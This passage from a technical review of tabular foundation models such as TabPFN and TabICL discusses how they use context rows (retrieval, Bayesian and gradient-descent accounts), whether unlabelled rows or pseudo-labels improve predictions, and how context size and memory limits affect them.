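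Across the 88 models, AUC on this copying test had a correlation of 0.89 with AUC on ordinary held-out rows, so the models that predict well also tend to be good at using an exact match. This is only weak evidence that they work by retrieval, because querying a model on its own context rows is much like measuring an ordinary model's training accuracy. A fully grown decision tree would also do very well on the test, and so could a network that learned by gradient descent in its forward pass, if it fitted the context closely.

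The second experiment restricted how attention compares rows. Attention uses two learned matrices to compute $q_i = W_Q h_i$ from the vector $h_i$ of a query row and $k_j = W_K h_j$ from the vector $h_j$ of a context row. The score is $q_i \cdot k_j$. Because the two matrices can differ, a high score need not mean that the rows are similar. For example, if $W_Q$ left every vector unchanged and $W_K$ rotated it by 90 degrees, two identical vectors would have a score of zero.

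Shaheen and colleagues forced the two matrices to be equal, $W_Q = W_K = W$. Their models also normalise queries and keys to a fixed length, so the identity that links attention to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator applies: the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a constant minus half the squared distance between $q_i$ and $k_j$. The constant is the same for every context row, so it cancels in the softmax:

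$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W h_i - W h_j\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The nearest row now always gets the largest weight, and the comparison is symmetric. Each layer computes a soft nearest-neighbour average, although $W$ still determines which differences between rows count.

If the models need a more flexible comparison than this, tying the matrices should lower their accuracy. The effect depended on the pretraining data:

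| Pretraining data | Average change in AUC from tying |
|---|---|
| Three tables that normally give weak models | +0.1088 |
| Three tables that normally give strong models | −0.0027 |
| The full corpus of 1,732 tables | +0.0001 |

Tying the matrices also improved models trained on two other weak tables. A weak table probably does not contain enough varied tasks to teach the network a good way of comparing rows, so building in a sensible one helps. With good data, the network learns an equally useful comparison by itself.

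The experiment shows that a symmetric comparison is enough for good accuracy in these models. It doesn't show that the models only average labels, because it left the values, the feed-forward layers and the number of layers unchanged. The gradient-descent construction is also compatible with tied queries and keys, since it uses the plain features $x$ for both.

In the third experiment, Shaheen and colleagues trained 52 models on one table each and compared their attention weights on the same two held-out tables. The rank correlation between two models' weights averaged 0.50 for pairs from the top quarter by AUC and 0.29 for pairs from the bottom quarter. The better models therefore weight the rows more similarly, even though they were trained on different data. Any shared method could produce this pattern, but the pattern would be surprising if each model used its own method.

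All these models represent each row as one vector and learned from real tables. Most of the leading models differ in at least one of these respects. Shaheen and colleagues note that their findings may not carry over fully to models trained only on synthetic data, and that they could not rule out mechanisms besides retrieval.

### Two ways to reach the same accuracy

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined TabPFN v2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, three released models that learned from synthetic tables. TabPFN v2 and Mitra keep a separate vector for every cell. On 49 classification datasets, the researchers looked for a simple rule that would reproduce each model's predictions from its internal activations.

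In TabPFN v2, attention is sharpest in the tenth of twelve layers, where it falls on a handful of context rows. Biloš and colleagues used these attention weights to take a weighted vote over the context labels. The resulting probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own output. The correlation was highest for two classes, at 0.93, and lowest for ten classes, at 0.80, where later layers contribute more.

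They found that distance between the raw features of the query row and the context rows explained on average 22% of the variation in these attention weights ($R^2 = 0.22$). Distance between the model's own representations of the rows, taken one layer earlier, explained 48%, and a similarity function fitted to those representations explained 60%. The model's measure of similarity between rows therefore differs considerably from closeness in the original columns.

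Replacing the attention pattern in this one layer with equal weights for all context rows cut accuracy from 87.4% to 48.8%, about the level of always guessing the most common class. The prediction therefore depends on selecting particular rows in this layer. Disabling the feed-forward part of any single layer caused a similar drop, so the selection is only one necessary part of a longer computation.

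An ordinary nearest-neighbour search on the model's activations also cannot replace the model. A vote among the five nearest rows in the tenth layer's representation agreed with TabPFN v2 on only 56% of the query rows, compared with 81% when the neighbours were chosen by raw features. Yet the model's representations predict its attention better than the raw features do. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that attention uses only certain directions in the representation, while a plain distance gives weight to all of them.

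TabICLv2 has no layer with such sharp attention. Its predictions follow a different rule: average the final vectors of the context rows in each class, and assign the query row to the class with the nearest average. The accuracies of the two rules show how much the models differ:

| Model | Full model | Attention-weighted vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
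| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |

The full models are within one percentage point of each other, yet the rule that works for TabPFN v2 fails on TabICLv2, and vice versa. Calling a class average "retrieval" also stretches the term, since the average pools every row of a class instead of picking out a few. For regression with TabICLv2, no simple rule reproduced the predictions. Biloš and colleagues present their rules as descriptions of how the output depends on the activations, and do not claim that the network literally computes them.

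The rules do help predict which changes to the data make the models less accurate. If a model relies on distances between rows, replacing every value with its rank in the column should lower its accuracy, because this keeps the order of the values but distorts the distances. With this change, TabPFN v2 lost 8.0 percentage points of accuracy and TabICLv2 lost 10.1, considerably more than an ordinary neural network trained on the altered rows. Mitra lost only 0.4 points, since it already converts its inputs to quantiles. Flipping the labels of the 15% of context rows that are most often close to other rows lowered the accuracy of all three models by about three to four points.

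### What researchers can read from the layers

Another way to study a model is with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the activations of one layer. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) applied probes to TabPFN v2 on artificial tables with known formulas.

Gupta and colleagues first gave TabPFN v2 many separate tables that followed the rule $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, with different coefficients in each. A probe trained on the pooled activations could not recover $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It succeeded only after the researchers merged the tables into one and added a column showing which coefficients applied to each row. They suspect that the successful probe mostly recognised which group a row belonged to. If TabPFN v2 fits linear coefficients internally, it does not seem to store them in the same form for every table. This counts against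 a simple version of the gradient-descent account, though a better probe might still find the coefficients.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the rule $z = a \cdot b + c$ and found that a linear probe could read the product $a \cdot b$ from the middle layers. They take this as evidence that the model computes the product first and then adds $c$. The probe results are consistent with that order but don't establish it, because the product equals $z - c$, so a linear probe can recover it from any layer that contains the answer $z$ and $c$. In their results, the answer was already readable at layer 5, while the product became clearly readable in the main test only at layer 6.

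The answer took a few more layers to reach a form that the model's output step could use. When Gupta and colleagues applied this step to earlier layers, it gave the right answer only from about layer 8. Cai, Liu and colleagues (*Thinking in Depth*, 2026) found a similar delay in other models. They trained a linear classifier on the final layer, applied it to every earlier layer and measured how far each layer moved the prediction towards or away from the true class. On 38 datasets, the last third of the layers accounted for 84% of this movement in TabICLv2, 61% in EXAONE-Tabular and 52% in TabPFN-3.

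Biloš and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 82.4% accuracy on TabICLv2's row vectors after the first of the twelve layers in which rows attend to one another, four points below the full model. This is compatible with the result from Cai and colleagues, who looked for class information in the form that the final layer uses, while Biloš and colleagues looked for it in any form. Much of the change in TabICLv2's later layers may therefore be a change of format, with only a small gain in accuracy.

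*Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of six tabular models, found that many of their layers repeat similar work. A small model built for the study, which applies a single layer several times, performed about as well as one with six separate layers. Gradient descent also applies the same update repeatedly, so this result is consistent with the model using gradient descent, but it is equally consistent with repeated rounds of comparing and averaging.

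### Rules or examples?

The accounts differ most clearly when the query row lies outside the range of the context. The workshop paper *Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* (2026) tested six models in settings that separate interpolation between known examples from extrapolation by a rule. Models with similar accuracy could behave very differently. In general, early layers acted more as if they were comparing examples, and deeper layers more as if they were applying a rule.

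Label averaging alone does not explain rule-like extrapolation, but it may be the first stage of a computation whose later layers do more. That would also explain why simple nearest-neighbour rules reproduce only part of a model's behaviour. The models' different strategies are consistent with the gap that Biloš and colleagues found between TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2.

*TabularMath* (2026) shows how limited the rule learning is. The benchmark's tables follow exact mathematical rules, and models must give the right whole number even for rows whose answers are larger than any label in the context. Fitting a short formula to the same rows recovers some rules that tabular foundation models miss. The context therefore contained enough information to find those rules, and the researchers attribute the failure to the kinds of pattern the models favour.

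A retrieval model would fail to extrapolate here because it averages known labels. A Bayesian model would also fail if its prior gave exact arithmetic rules almost no probability, and so would a network that ran gradient descent on the wrong kind of function. Failures of extrapolation therefore show what a model has not learned to do, but seldom which method it uses.

### Predictions that contradict each other

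A sharper test of the Bayesian account asks whether a model's predictions fit together. Suppose a table of wines has columns for colour and quality. A model gives a certain bottle a 70% chance of being red, and it gives the bottle a 60% chance of being good if red and 40% if white. By the law of total probability, the chance of a good wine when the colour is unknown should be

$$0.7 \cdot 0.6 + 0.3 \cdot 0.4 = 0.54.$$

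In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) compared such a mixture with the prediction the model makes directly when the colour column is removed from the table. They measured the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two predictions give to the same event. In the example, a direct prediction of 0.50 would mean a gap of 0.04.

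The test covered six models on ten classification datasets, and four of those models on seven regression datasets. Every model failed on every dataset it was tested on. In classification the average gaps were small, from 0.001 to about 0.06, but the gaps on single rows could be much larger. For TabPFN-3 on the wine data, the average gap was 0.02 and the largest was 0.66. A second test checked whether predicting colour and then quality gives the same joint probabilities as predicting quality and then colour. The gaps there were larger, and in one regression case the average reached 0.48.

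No single joint distribution over the columns could produce all these predictions. As a result, when a cell is missing, averaging over its possible values gives a different prediction from dropping the column. More accurate models were not clearly more consistent.

An ideal Bayesian could fail the same test, so the results may be less damaging to the Bayesian account than they look. The direct prediction comes from a context without the colour column, and the mixture comes from a context with it. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of wine table. In the first, 80% of the wines are good and all are red. In the second, 20% are good and all are white. The context is a single good white wine.

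Without the colour column, the Bayesian knows only that one wine was good. This makes the first kind of table 80% likely, so the next wine is good with a probability of $0.8 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.68$. With the colour column, the Bayesian knows that the table is of the second kind, so the next wine is certainly white and has a 20% chance of being good. Both answers are correct given their data, but they differ by 0.48.

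Klötergens and colleagues know that their conditions are stricter than the classical ones. The classical test would keep the same context throughout, but current models cannot predict quality for a bottle whose colour is not given when the context has a colour column. Marking the colour as missing does not solve this, because a model may treat the missing value itself as information. The true data-generating distribution passes both tests because it has nothing to learn from the context. A gap therefore proves that the model has not fully learned that distribution, but the same is true of an ideal Bayesian with limited data.

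Approximation error adds to the gap, and it can be very small. Klötergens and colleagues prove that the squared gap is at most the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the truth and the two predictions. A gap of 0.02 therefore implies a combined excess log loss of at least only 0.0004, while a gap of 0.66 implies at least 0.44, which is serious. The part of the gap that comes from limited data should shrink as the context grows, so repeating the test with more rows would help separate it from approximation error.

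The Bayesian account is therefore well supported on data from the training distribution, but it explains little about how a network computes its answer. The retrieval account better explains transfer between unrelated tables. The gradient descent account has the most exact construction of the three, but the least evidence that the process happens inside full-size tabular models.

### How far is this a memory?

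McCarter notes in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) that "fitting" the first TabPFN only stores the training data. The term "non-parametric memory" is accurate in this sense, and the copying test shows that good models can find a stored label when the query row exactly matches a stored row.

The model is less like a memory in how it uses the rows. In a nearest-neighbour method, each stored row stays unchanged, and a user can see which rows produced a prediction. In a tabular foundation model, the context rows also attend to one another, so the stored vector for one loan reflects the other loans in the table and their labels. TabPFN-3's last step in classification is a weighted average of context labels, but the weights come from vectors that many rows have shaped, so a high weight on one loan doesn't mean that this loan alone was responsible for the prediction.

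*Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* replaces the final layer of models such as TabPFN and TabICL with an explicit similarity function, so that every prediction is a weighted average of labels and users can see the weights. This shows them whether a prediction depends on a few rows or several hundred. The earlier layers, which determine the similarity, are still as hard to interpret as before.

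"Memory" describes well where the model keeps information about a table, but only partly describes how the model uses it. TabPFN v2 comes closest to looking up individual cases, because it attends sharply to a few rows. TabICLv2 is closer to summarising each class and comparing the query row with the summaries, though it computes new summaries for each context.

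## Can rows without labels improve the predictions?

Tables often have labels for only a few rows. A bank knows the income of everyone who applied for a loan this year, but it will take years to find out who repays. Semi-supervised learning tries to use the unlabelled rows alongside the labelled ones.

A tabular model can use unlabelled rows in two ways. The user can add them to the context, or the model can use the other query rows when it predicts each one, since query rows usually arrive in a batch. In the second case, the prediction for one loan depends on which other loans are in the batch. Statisticians call such a method transductive, and they use "inductive" for a method that predicts each query row on its own.

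### Can query rows influence one another?

Rows without labels cannot improve TabPFN's predictions, because query rows attend only to labelled rows. *TabPFN* (2022) describes two attention modules that share their weights. One lets the labelled rows attend to one another, and the other lets each query row attend to the labelled rows, but not to itself or other query rows. *TabFlex* (2025) and *Grables* (2026) describe TabPFN's design in the same way, and TabPFN-3 keeps it.

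TabICL's query rows also attend to the labelled rows, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*. Cai and colleagues write that in TabICLv2 each row's attention weights sum to one over the labelled rows, so rows without labels get zero weight. TabFM works the same way, and Kong and colleagues point out that users can therefore split or reorder a batch of query rows without changing any prediction.

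It is less clear whether LimiX lets query rows attend to each other. *LimiX* (2025) describes its training task as predicting masked cells of a query row from that row's other cells and the context, which a model could do with or without attention between query rows. *LimiX-2* (2026) sometimes masks whole columns or blocks across the query rows and predicts them from "the remaining observations and the context set", which could include other query rows.

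Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, write that no current tabular foundation model is designed to exploit other test rows. They found that some software lets test rows affect one another anyway, through shared preprocessing or shortcuts that save computation. For example, the retrieval method that Ning and colleagues tested groups similar query rows and gives each group one shared context. Kobialka and colleagues want benchmarks to state whether they allow this, because a method that uses the other test rows has information that other methods lack.

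Apart from such side effects, the released versions of TabPFN and TabICL are designed not to use unlabelled data, so their prediction for a loan is the same whether the batch contains one application or a million.

### The query row is itself unlabelled data

The one exception is the query row's own features. They determine where the model makes its prediction, but they can also be evidence about what kind of table this is.

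Suppose that there are two equally common kinds of table. In the first, 20% of the labels are positive and 10% of the rows have a high value of some feature. In the second, 80% of the labels are positive and 90% of the rows have a high value. Within each table, the feature has no connection with the label. If a query row has a high value and there is no context at all, the second kind of table is 90% likely, so the chance of a positive label is

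$$0.9 \cdot 0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.74.$$

Without the feature, the answer would be 0.5. Two more unlabelled rows with high values would raise it to 0.80 by making the second kind of table almost certain.

Rows without labels can improve the predictions only if the prior links the distribution of the features to the rule for the labels. Kobialka and colleagues call a prior without such a link separable. They show that the usual causal-graph priors are not separable, because one random graph generates both the features and the label. They also trained a small TabICL on a prior simple enough to calculate the ideal predictions exactly. With two context rows, the model's predictions shifted with the query's features almost exactly as the ideal predictions do.

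The effect fades as labelled rows accumulate, because the model can then infer the kind of table from the labels. It can also make predictions worse. If no process in the prior matches the real table, the model may settle on one that explains the features well but the labels badly, and Kobialka and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse the predictions can get. They do not know whether the effect helps or hurts current models in practice.

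### Why one layer of attention cannot use unlabelled rows

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, studied the other kind of unlabelled row, the kind that sits in the context with its label missing. Each of their tasks has two equally common classes, $+1$ and $-1$. A row of class $y$ has the features

$$x = y\mu + \xi,$$

where $\mu$ is a random direction of length one, drawn anew for each task, and $\xi$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The classes therefore form two round clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Each context label is visible with some fixed probability, and a missing label enters the model as 0.

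The model uses linear attention, the version without a softmax that von Oswald and colleagues used for their gradient-descent construction. Write $X$ for the matrix with one context row per line and $y$ for the column of labels, including the zeros. A single layer can compute

$$x \cdot X^\top y = x \cdot \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

and a row with $y_i = 0$ adds nothing to this sum. The theorem of Li and colleagues says that a single layer cannot do better. With squared error as the loss, the optimal layer predicts the sign of $x \cdot \hat\mu_s$, where $\hat\mu_s$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the labelled rows. This is the best classifier for someone who has only the labelled rows.

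Coding missing labels as zero is only part of the reason a single layer doesn't benefit from unlabelled rows. The layer can form the matrix $X^\top X$, which includes those rows, but without the labels it can only multiply this matrix by a vector fixed in its weights. Every task has a different $\mu$, which is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite direction, so no fixed vector helps on average.

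Li and colleagues confirmed this by training such models on tasks with ten features and $\sigma = 1$. With 10 labelled rows in the context, adding about 10,000 unlabelled rows did not change the one-layer model's accuracy.

Yet the unlabelled rows contain a lot of information. For large $n$, the matrix $X^\top X / n$ approaches $\mu\mu^\top + \sigma^2 I$, so the rows spread out most along the line through the two class centres. With enough unlabelled rows, a model can find that line and needs labels only to decide which end is $+1$. In this limit, Li and colleagues derive an error rate of

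$$Q(1/\sigma) + Q(\sqrt{m}/\sigma) - 2\,Q(1/\sigma)\,Q(\sqrt{m}/\sigma)$$

for $m$ labelled rows, where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the error that no classifier can avoid, and the second is the chance that the labels pick the wrong end. For $\sigma = 1$ and $m = 10$ the total is 15.9%, almost exactly the unavoidable error. Their formula for the one-layer model gives about 24%.

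### How depth produces pseudo-labels

With more layers, the network can estimate the direction $\mu$ by

$$\hat\mu = \sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i\,(X^\top X)^i X^\top y, \qquad K = \frac{3^L - 3}{2},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. One layer has only the term $i = 0$, two layers reach $i = 3$ and five layers reach $i = 120$. The powers grow this fast because each layer can multiply together features that earlier layers have already multiplied. The network cannot choose all the coefficients $a_i$ freely, though, as they depend on at most $2L$ adjustable numbers.

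Each extra factor of $X^\top X$ amounts to a round of pseudo-labelling. The first estimate, $\hat\mu_0 = X^\top y$, uses only the labelled rows. Multiplying by $X$ gives $\hat y = X\hat\mu_0$, a score for every context row, so the unlabelled rows now have a positive or negative number in place of zero. Multiplying by $X^\top$ re-estimates the direction from these scores:

$$\hat\mu_1 = X^\top \hat y = (X^\top X)\,X^\top y.$$

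This resembles expectation-maximisation (EM), a classical algorithm that alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the model to the guesses.

Take one labelled row, $(1, 1)$ with label $+1$, and two unlabelled rows, $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$. The first estimate is $X^\top y = (1, 1)$. For a query at $(1, -2)$ it gives $1 - 2 = -1$, so the query goes into class $-1$. Scoring the context rows with the same estimate gives 2, 3 and $-3$, and the second estimate is

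$$2\,(1, 1) + 3\,(3, 0) - 3\,(-3, 0) = (20, 2).$$

For the query this gives $20 - 4 = 16$, so its predicted class changes to $+1$. The unlabelled rows have turned the estimate towards the first feature, where the data vary most. If the network adds the two estimates with weights $a_0$ and $a_1$, the query's score is $-a_0 + 16a_1$, and the prediction is $+1$ whenever $a_1 > a_0/16$.

The second answer is better if the classes are separated along the direction of greatest spread. They are in Li and colleagues' setting, because the noise is equally large in all directions and any extra spread must come from the distance between the classes. In that case, $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ probably belong to opposite classes, and the labelled row shows which is which.

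The result would be worse if the first feature varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose the class is the sign of the second feature. Then the query belongs to class $-1$, the first estimate was right, and each later round of pseudo-labelling turns the estimate further away from the second feature.

The choice of units alone can cause this. If someone records the first feature in units ten times as large, the rows become $(0.1, 1)$, $(0.3, 0)$ and $(-0.3, 0)$, and the query becomes $(0.1, -2)$. The second estimate is now about $(0.12, 1.01)$, which puts the query back into class $-1$, although the cases themselves haven't changed. Real tables mix features such as age, income and postcode, so the direction of greatest spread depends heavily on preprocessing.

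In Li and colleagues' experiments, two layers gave most of the improvement, and five came close to an estimator that uses the direction of greatest spread directly. This estimator combines a direction computed from the labelled rows alone with one corrected by the unlabelled rows. With few labels, the best mixture relied almost entirely on the corrected direction. As the share of labelled rows rose, the weight shifted steadily toward the direction from the labelled rows alone.

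Released tabular models have far more than two layers, but the extra depth does not help them use unlabelled rows. Li and colleagues trained their deep models on tasks with missing labels and let all context rows attend to one another, labelled or not. TabPFN and TabICL had neither this training nor this attention pattern.

### Other shapes of data

Two later papers reach similar conclusions for different kinds of data. Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*, assume that the rows lie on a curved surface and that the classes are regions of it. On a rolled-up sheet, for example, two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. The first stage of their transformer links nearby rows, labelled or not, and uses these links to compute new coordinates that follow the surface. The second stage runs gradient descent on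 the few labelled rows in these coordinates, inside the forward pass.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, also assume that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, but they allow any number of classes and use softmax attention in the first layer. Their four-layer transformer runs several times. In each run, it estimates the probability that each unlabelled row belongs to each class, uses these probabilities to update its estimates of the class centres, and appends the new estimates to its input for the next run.

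| | Li and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Liu and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed data | Two round clouds | Regions of a curved surface | Several round clouds |
| Use of unlabelled rows | Repeated scoring and refitting | New coordinates from links between nearby rows | EM over several runs |
| Which rows are unlabelled | Extra context rows | The query rows | The query rows |
| What they prove | One layer fails, two or more can succeed | Suitable weights exist for each stage | Error bound that falls with more unlabelled rows |

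For $N$ labelled and $M$ unlabelled rows, Liu and Yang prove that the squared error of the estimated class centres is at most proportional to $1/(N + \sqrt[4]{M})$, provided there are enough labelled rows to start from. The fourth root makes the guaranteed benefit small. In this bound, 10,000 unlabelled rows count for about as much as 10 labelled ones, up to constants. The real benefit may be larger, since the bound is only an upper limit on the error. In their experiments with three classes and 5 labelled rows, accuracy rose as the number of unlabelled rows increased from 1 to 10 to 20. It rose more when the classes were less noisy and overlapped less.

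Fan and colleagues measured larger effects. On points from a cylinder, their model beat the strongest alternative by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points and reached about 90% accuracy once a quarter of the 100 points had labels. They then trained it only on simple synthetic surfaces and tested it on sequences of 100 generated images that gradually morph from one picture into another. It reached about 77% accuracy with 15 labels and more than 62% with three.

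An ordinary transformer can learn something similar without the two built-in stages. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on tasks made from photographs, with 3% of the rows labelled, the transformer performed poorly with fewer than about 1,000 training tasks and improved abruptly at around 1,200. Its internal vectors began to separate the classes at the same point.

All three papers test their models on data that has, or nearly has, the structure the theory assumes. Real tables may not have that structure.

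### Training a tabular model to read unlabelled rows

The most direct remedy is to include unlabelled rows in pretraining. Kobialka and colleagues did this with SemiTabICL, a TabICL variant with 8.5 million parameters trained on TabICLv2's synthetic tables. It processes unlabelled context rows like labelled ones, but adds a learned "no label" vector in place of the label's vector.

They tested it on real classification tables with 16, 32, 64 or 96 labelled rows and several times as many unlabelled ones. Accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points higher than for an otherwise identical model that had no unlabelled rows in training or testing, a small but consistent gain. The unlabelled rows were separate from the test rows, which makes the comparison clean. It is still unknown whether a full-size model would gain as much.

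### Feeding a frozen model its own predictions

Pseudo-labels let a frozen model use unlabeled rows without new pretraining. The attention mask normally excludes these rows, but the model can use a row once its missing label is filled in with the model's own prediction.

Li and colleagues applied this principle in a loop with TabPFN v2. The model first predicts the unlabelled rows from the labelled ones. These predictions go into the context as soft labels, numbers that also express how confident the model is, and the model then predicts the unlabelled rows again from the enlarged context. The procedure runs for up to five rounds and keeps the round with the most confident predictions. This choice requires no further labels, but the procedure cannot detect when the model is confident and wrong.

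The test used 17 real two-class tables, with 10 labelled and 10 unlabelled rows and 100 random splits per table. Average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.8% after one round, 72.4% after two and 73.2% after five. Accuracy improved on 15 tables and fell on two. On four tables, it rose by more than a tenth of its original value.

These four gains look less impressive next to the class frequencies that Li and colleagues list in the same table:

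| OpenML table | Share of the larger class | Accuracy without the loop | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1049 | 87.8% | 72.0% | 81.4% |
| 1464 | 76.2% | 60.5% | 72.2% |
| 40701 | 85.9% | 66.5% | 77.7% |
| 40983 | 94.6% | 79.7% | 92.8% |

On all four, always guessing the larger class would have been more accurate than the model after five rounds. The loop may therefore have raised accuracy partly by making the model predict that class more often, since most pseudo-labels belong to it. On the six tables whose classes are close to equal in size, the average gain was only 1.4 percentage points, and most of that came from one table, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 77.1%. A measure such as AUC, which does not reward a general shift towards one class, would show how much better the model became at telling the classes apart.

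### Adding rows to a full context

Ning and colleagues tried something similar with TabPFN-3 and many more labels. They used 19 tables from TabArena, whose smallest table supplies about 500 labelled context rows. They measured how the error changed when they added pseudo-labelled query rows or synthetic rows to the full context.

| Rows added to the context | Median change in error | Tables improved |
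|---|---|---|
| All query rows with predicted labels | +12.7% | 3 of 19 |
| Query rows from the other half of the batch | +2.3% | 5 of 19 |
| The same, only predictions with at least 90% confidence | +0.6% | 2 of 14 |
| The same for regression, only the narrower predictions | −0.05% | 4 of 5 |
| Copies of context rows with small random changes | +6.2% | 2 of 19 |
| Blends of two context rows | +3.0% | 1 of 19 |
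| 32 synthetic rows optimised by gradient descent | +0.1% | 9 of 19 |

The first two lines differ in whether the context includes the query row's own pseudo-label. If it does, the model can match the row with itself and copy the label, which probably makes the model more confident in its earlier prediction. In the second version, each half of the batch gets pseudo-labels only from the other half, and most of the damage disappears.

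The earlier example with slopes of 8 and 12 shows how pseudo-labels create false confidence. One context row gave the slope of 12 a probability of 0.73 and led to a prediction of 21.8 at $x = 2$. Adding this prediction to the context as though it were an observed label raises the probability of the steeper slope to 0.99 and moves the prediction to 23.9. The features in that example carry no information about the slope, so the pseudo-label adds nothing to what the model had already inferred from the labelled row. Pseudo-labels can help only where the features of the unlabelled rows carry information about the labels.

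The optimised rows had little effect on the error. Ning and colleagues extended this test to more tables and up to 512 added rows. In only 10 of 171 cases did the error fall by more than 0.5% and most test splits improve. On a table of concrete strengths, 32 optimised rows lowered the error by 0.7%, while the same rows before optimisation raised it slightly, so the optimisation helped there. But the median effect of adding optimised rows was about the same as that of adding plain noise rows.

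### Is it a matter of few labels versus many?

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is the number of labels, and it probably matters. Ten labelled rows leave a model very unsure about the task, so any structure in the unlabelled rows can help. With 500 labelled rows, the context already contains plenty of information about the features too, and the errors in the pseudo-labels outweigh the information they add. Li and colleagues' estimators followed this pattern in their synthetic tasks.

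Kobialka and colleagues also tried adding confident pseudo-labelled rows to the context of their ordinary model, which lowered accuracy in almost every setting. The loss grew with the number of labelled rows, as the explanation predicts. But accuracy already fell with 16 labels, close to the 10 at which Li and colleagues saw gains.

The number of labels therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used soft labels and a different model, while Kobialka and colleagues added only confident predictions. The uneven classes in Li's tables probably matter too. The table with the second-largest gain in accuracy, a set of 748 blood donors, is also among the 19 that Ning and colleagues used. An easy direct comparison would be to run the same loop on it with 10, 50 and 500 labels and score the results by AUC.

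## How much depends on which rows are in the context, and how many?

Attention compares every context row with every other and produces a score for each comparison. At two bytes per score, one attention operation produces 200 megabytes of scores for 10,000 rows and 2 terabytes for a million rows, far more than a graphics processor can hold. Yet TabPFN's limit rose from 1,000 rows in 2022 to a million in 2026, partly because the newer versions compress each row into one vector and compute attention in pieces.

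### Computing attention in pieces

Attention outputs the sum of the context rows' weighted values divided by the sum of their weights. Software can therefore process the rows in blocks and keep only the two running sums, as *Chunked TabPFN* (Sergazinov and Yin, 2025) does for TabPFN v2. In the first worked example, the weights were 0.368, 1 and 0.018 for rows with labels 10, 20 and 40. After two rows, the sums are 23.68 and 1.368. The third row adds 0.72 and 0.018, and the ratio is again 17.6. The method also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the sums, since the exponentials could otherwise overflow. Memory use then depends on the block size, while the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

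TabPFN-3 needs a further way to save memory, because its early stages hold a vector of 128 numbers for every cell. For a million rows and 200 features, one copy of these vectors takes about 51 GB. Prior Labs therefore splits the computation into two passes. The first computes each column's 128 summary vectors over all the context rows, a few columns at a time. The second processes the rows in fixed-size pieces that all use the stored summaries, so the result is the same as in the full computation. At the largest table sizes, this cuts peak memory to about a fifth.

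Neither method reduces the number of comparisons. According to *TabPFN-3.5*, above 128,000 rows, computing time still grows with the square of the number of rows, so two million rows would take TabPFN-3 about seven minutes instead of just under two minutes.

A cache saves this work on later predictions if it is small enough to keep. TabPFN-2.5 had to store vectors for every cell. TabPFN-3 stores, for each row, one key and one value of 64 numbers in each of 24 layers, plus a final vector of 512 numbers. That comes to about 7 kilobytes per row, or 7 GB for a million rows. The keys and values would take eight times as much space if the query rows used all eight of the model's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) instead of sharing one. Moving the cache through memory still limits the speed of a single prediction more than arithmetic does. If the cache does not fit on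 the graphics processor, the software has to copy it there for each call, as Chistyakov and colleagues did with TabICLv2 in one of their timing tests.

### Do more rows help?

A longer context also dilutes attention. Suppose one context row has a score 5 points above each of the others, which makes its weight $e^5 \approx 148$ times each of theirs. It gets 13% of the attention among 1,000 rows, but only 0.015% among a million, where it would need a lead of 11.9 points to get 13%. To counter this dilution, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 rescale their attention according to the number of rows.

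Chen and colleagues warn that contexts much longer than those in pretraining can lower accuracy. Sergazinov and Yin found little sign of this in TabPFN v2, which was designed for at most 10,000 rows. On 15 large tables from TabArena, the average AUC kept rising up to 100,000 rows, while the average regression error stopped falling at around 20,000. Performance clearly improved with more rows on about half of the tables and stayed flat on the rest.

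Adding context rows can keep improving predictions, but only slightly. On Higgs, a table of simulated particle collisions, Ning and colleagues measured a log loss of 0.489 for TabPFN-3 with 900,000 context rows and 0.476 with 2.9 million, a drop of less than 3% for about three times as many rows.

### Retrieval by distance

Retrieval keeps the context short by choosing different rows for different queries. Thomas, Ma and colleagues tried the simplest version in *Retrieval & Fine-Tuning for In-Context Tabular Models* (2024), when TabPFN could take only about 1,000 rows. They standardised the features, found the rows nearest to each query row by ordinary distance and gave TabPFN only those. The number of neighbours was ten times the square root of the number of rows in the table, up to a fixed maximum.

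Researchers expected that using only the nearest rows as context would help with large tables, but it also helped with small ones. On an artificial table of 1,000 points arranged in three pairs of concentric circles, TabPFN failed to separate the two classes even with every point in its context. It succeeded when its context held only the 100 points nearest to the one being classified. A local context makes the task simpler because a small piece of a circle is almost a straight line.

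Thomas and colleagues then fine-tuned TabPFN on retrieved contexts, and called the result LoCalPFN. These are its average AUCs on 95 classification tables:

| Method | Tables under 2,000 rows | Larger tables |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours alone | 0.781 | 0.848 |
| TabPFN, random context | 0.849 | 0.884 |
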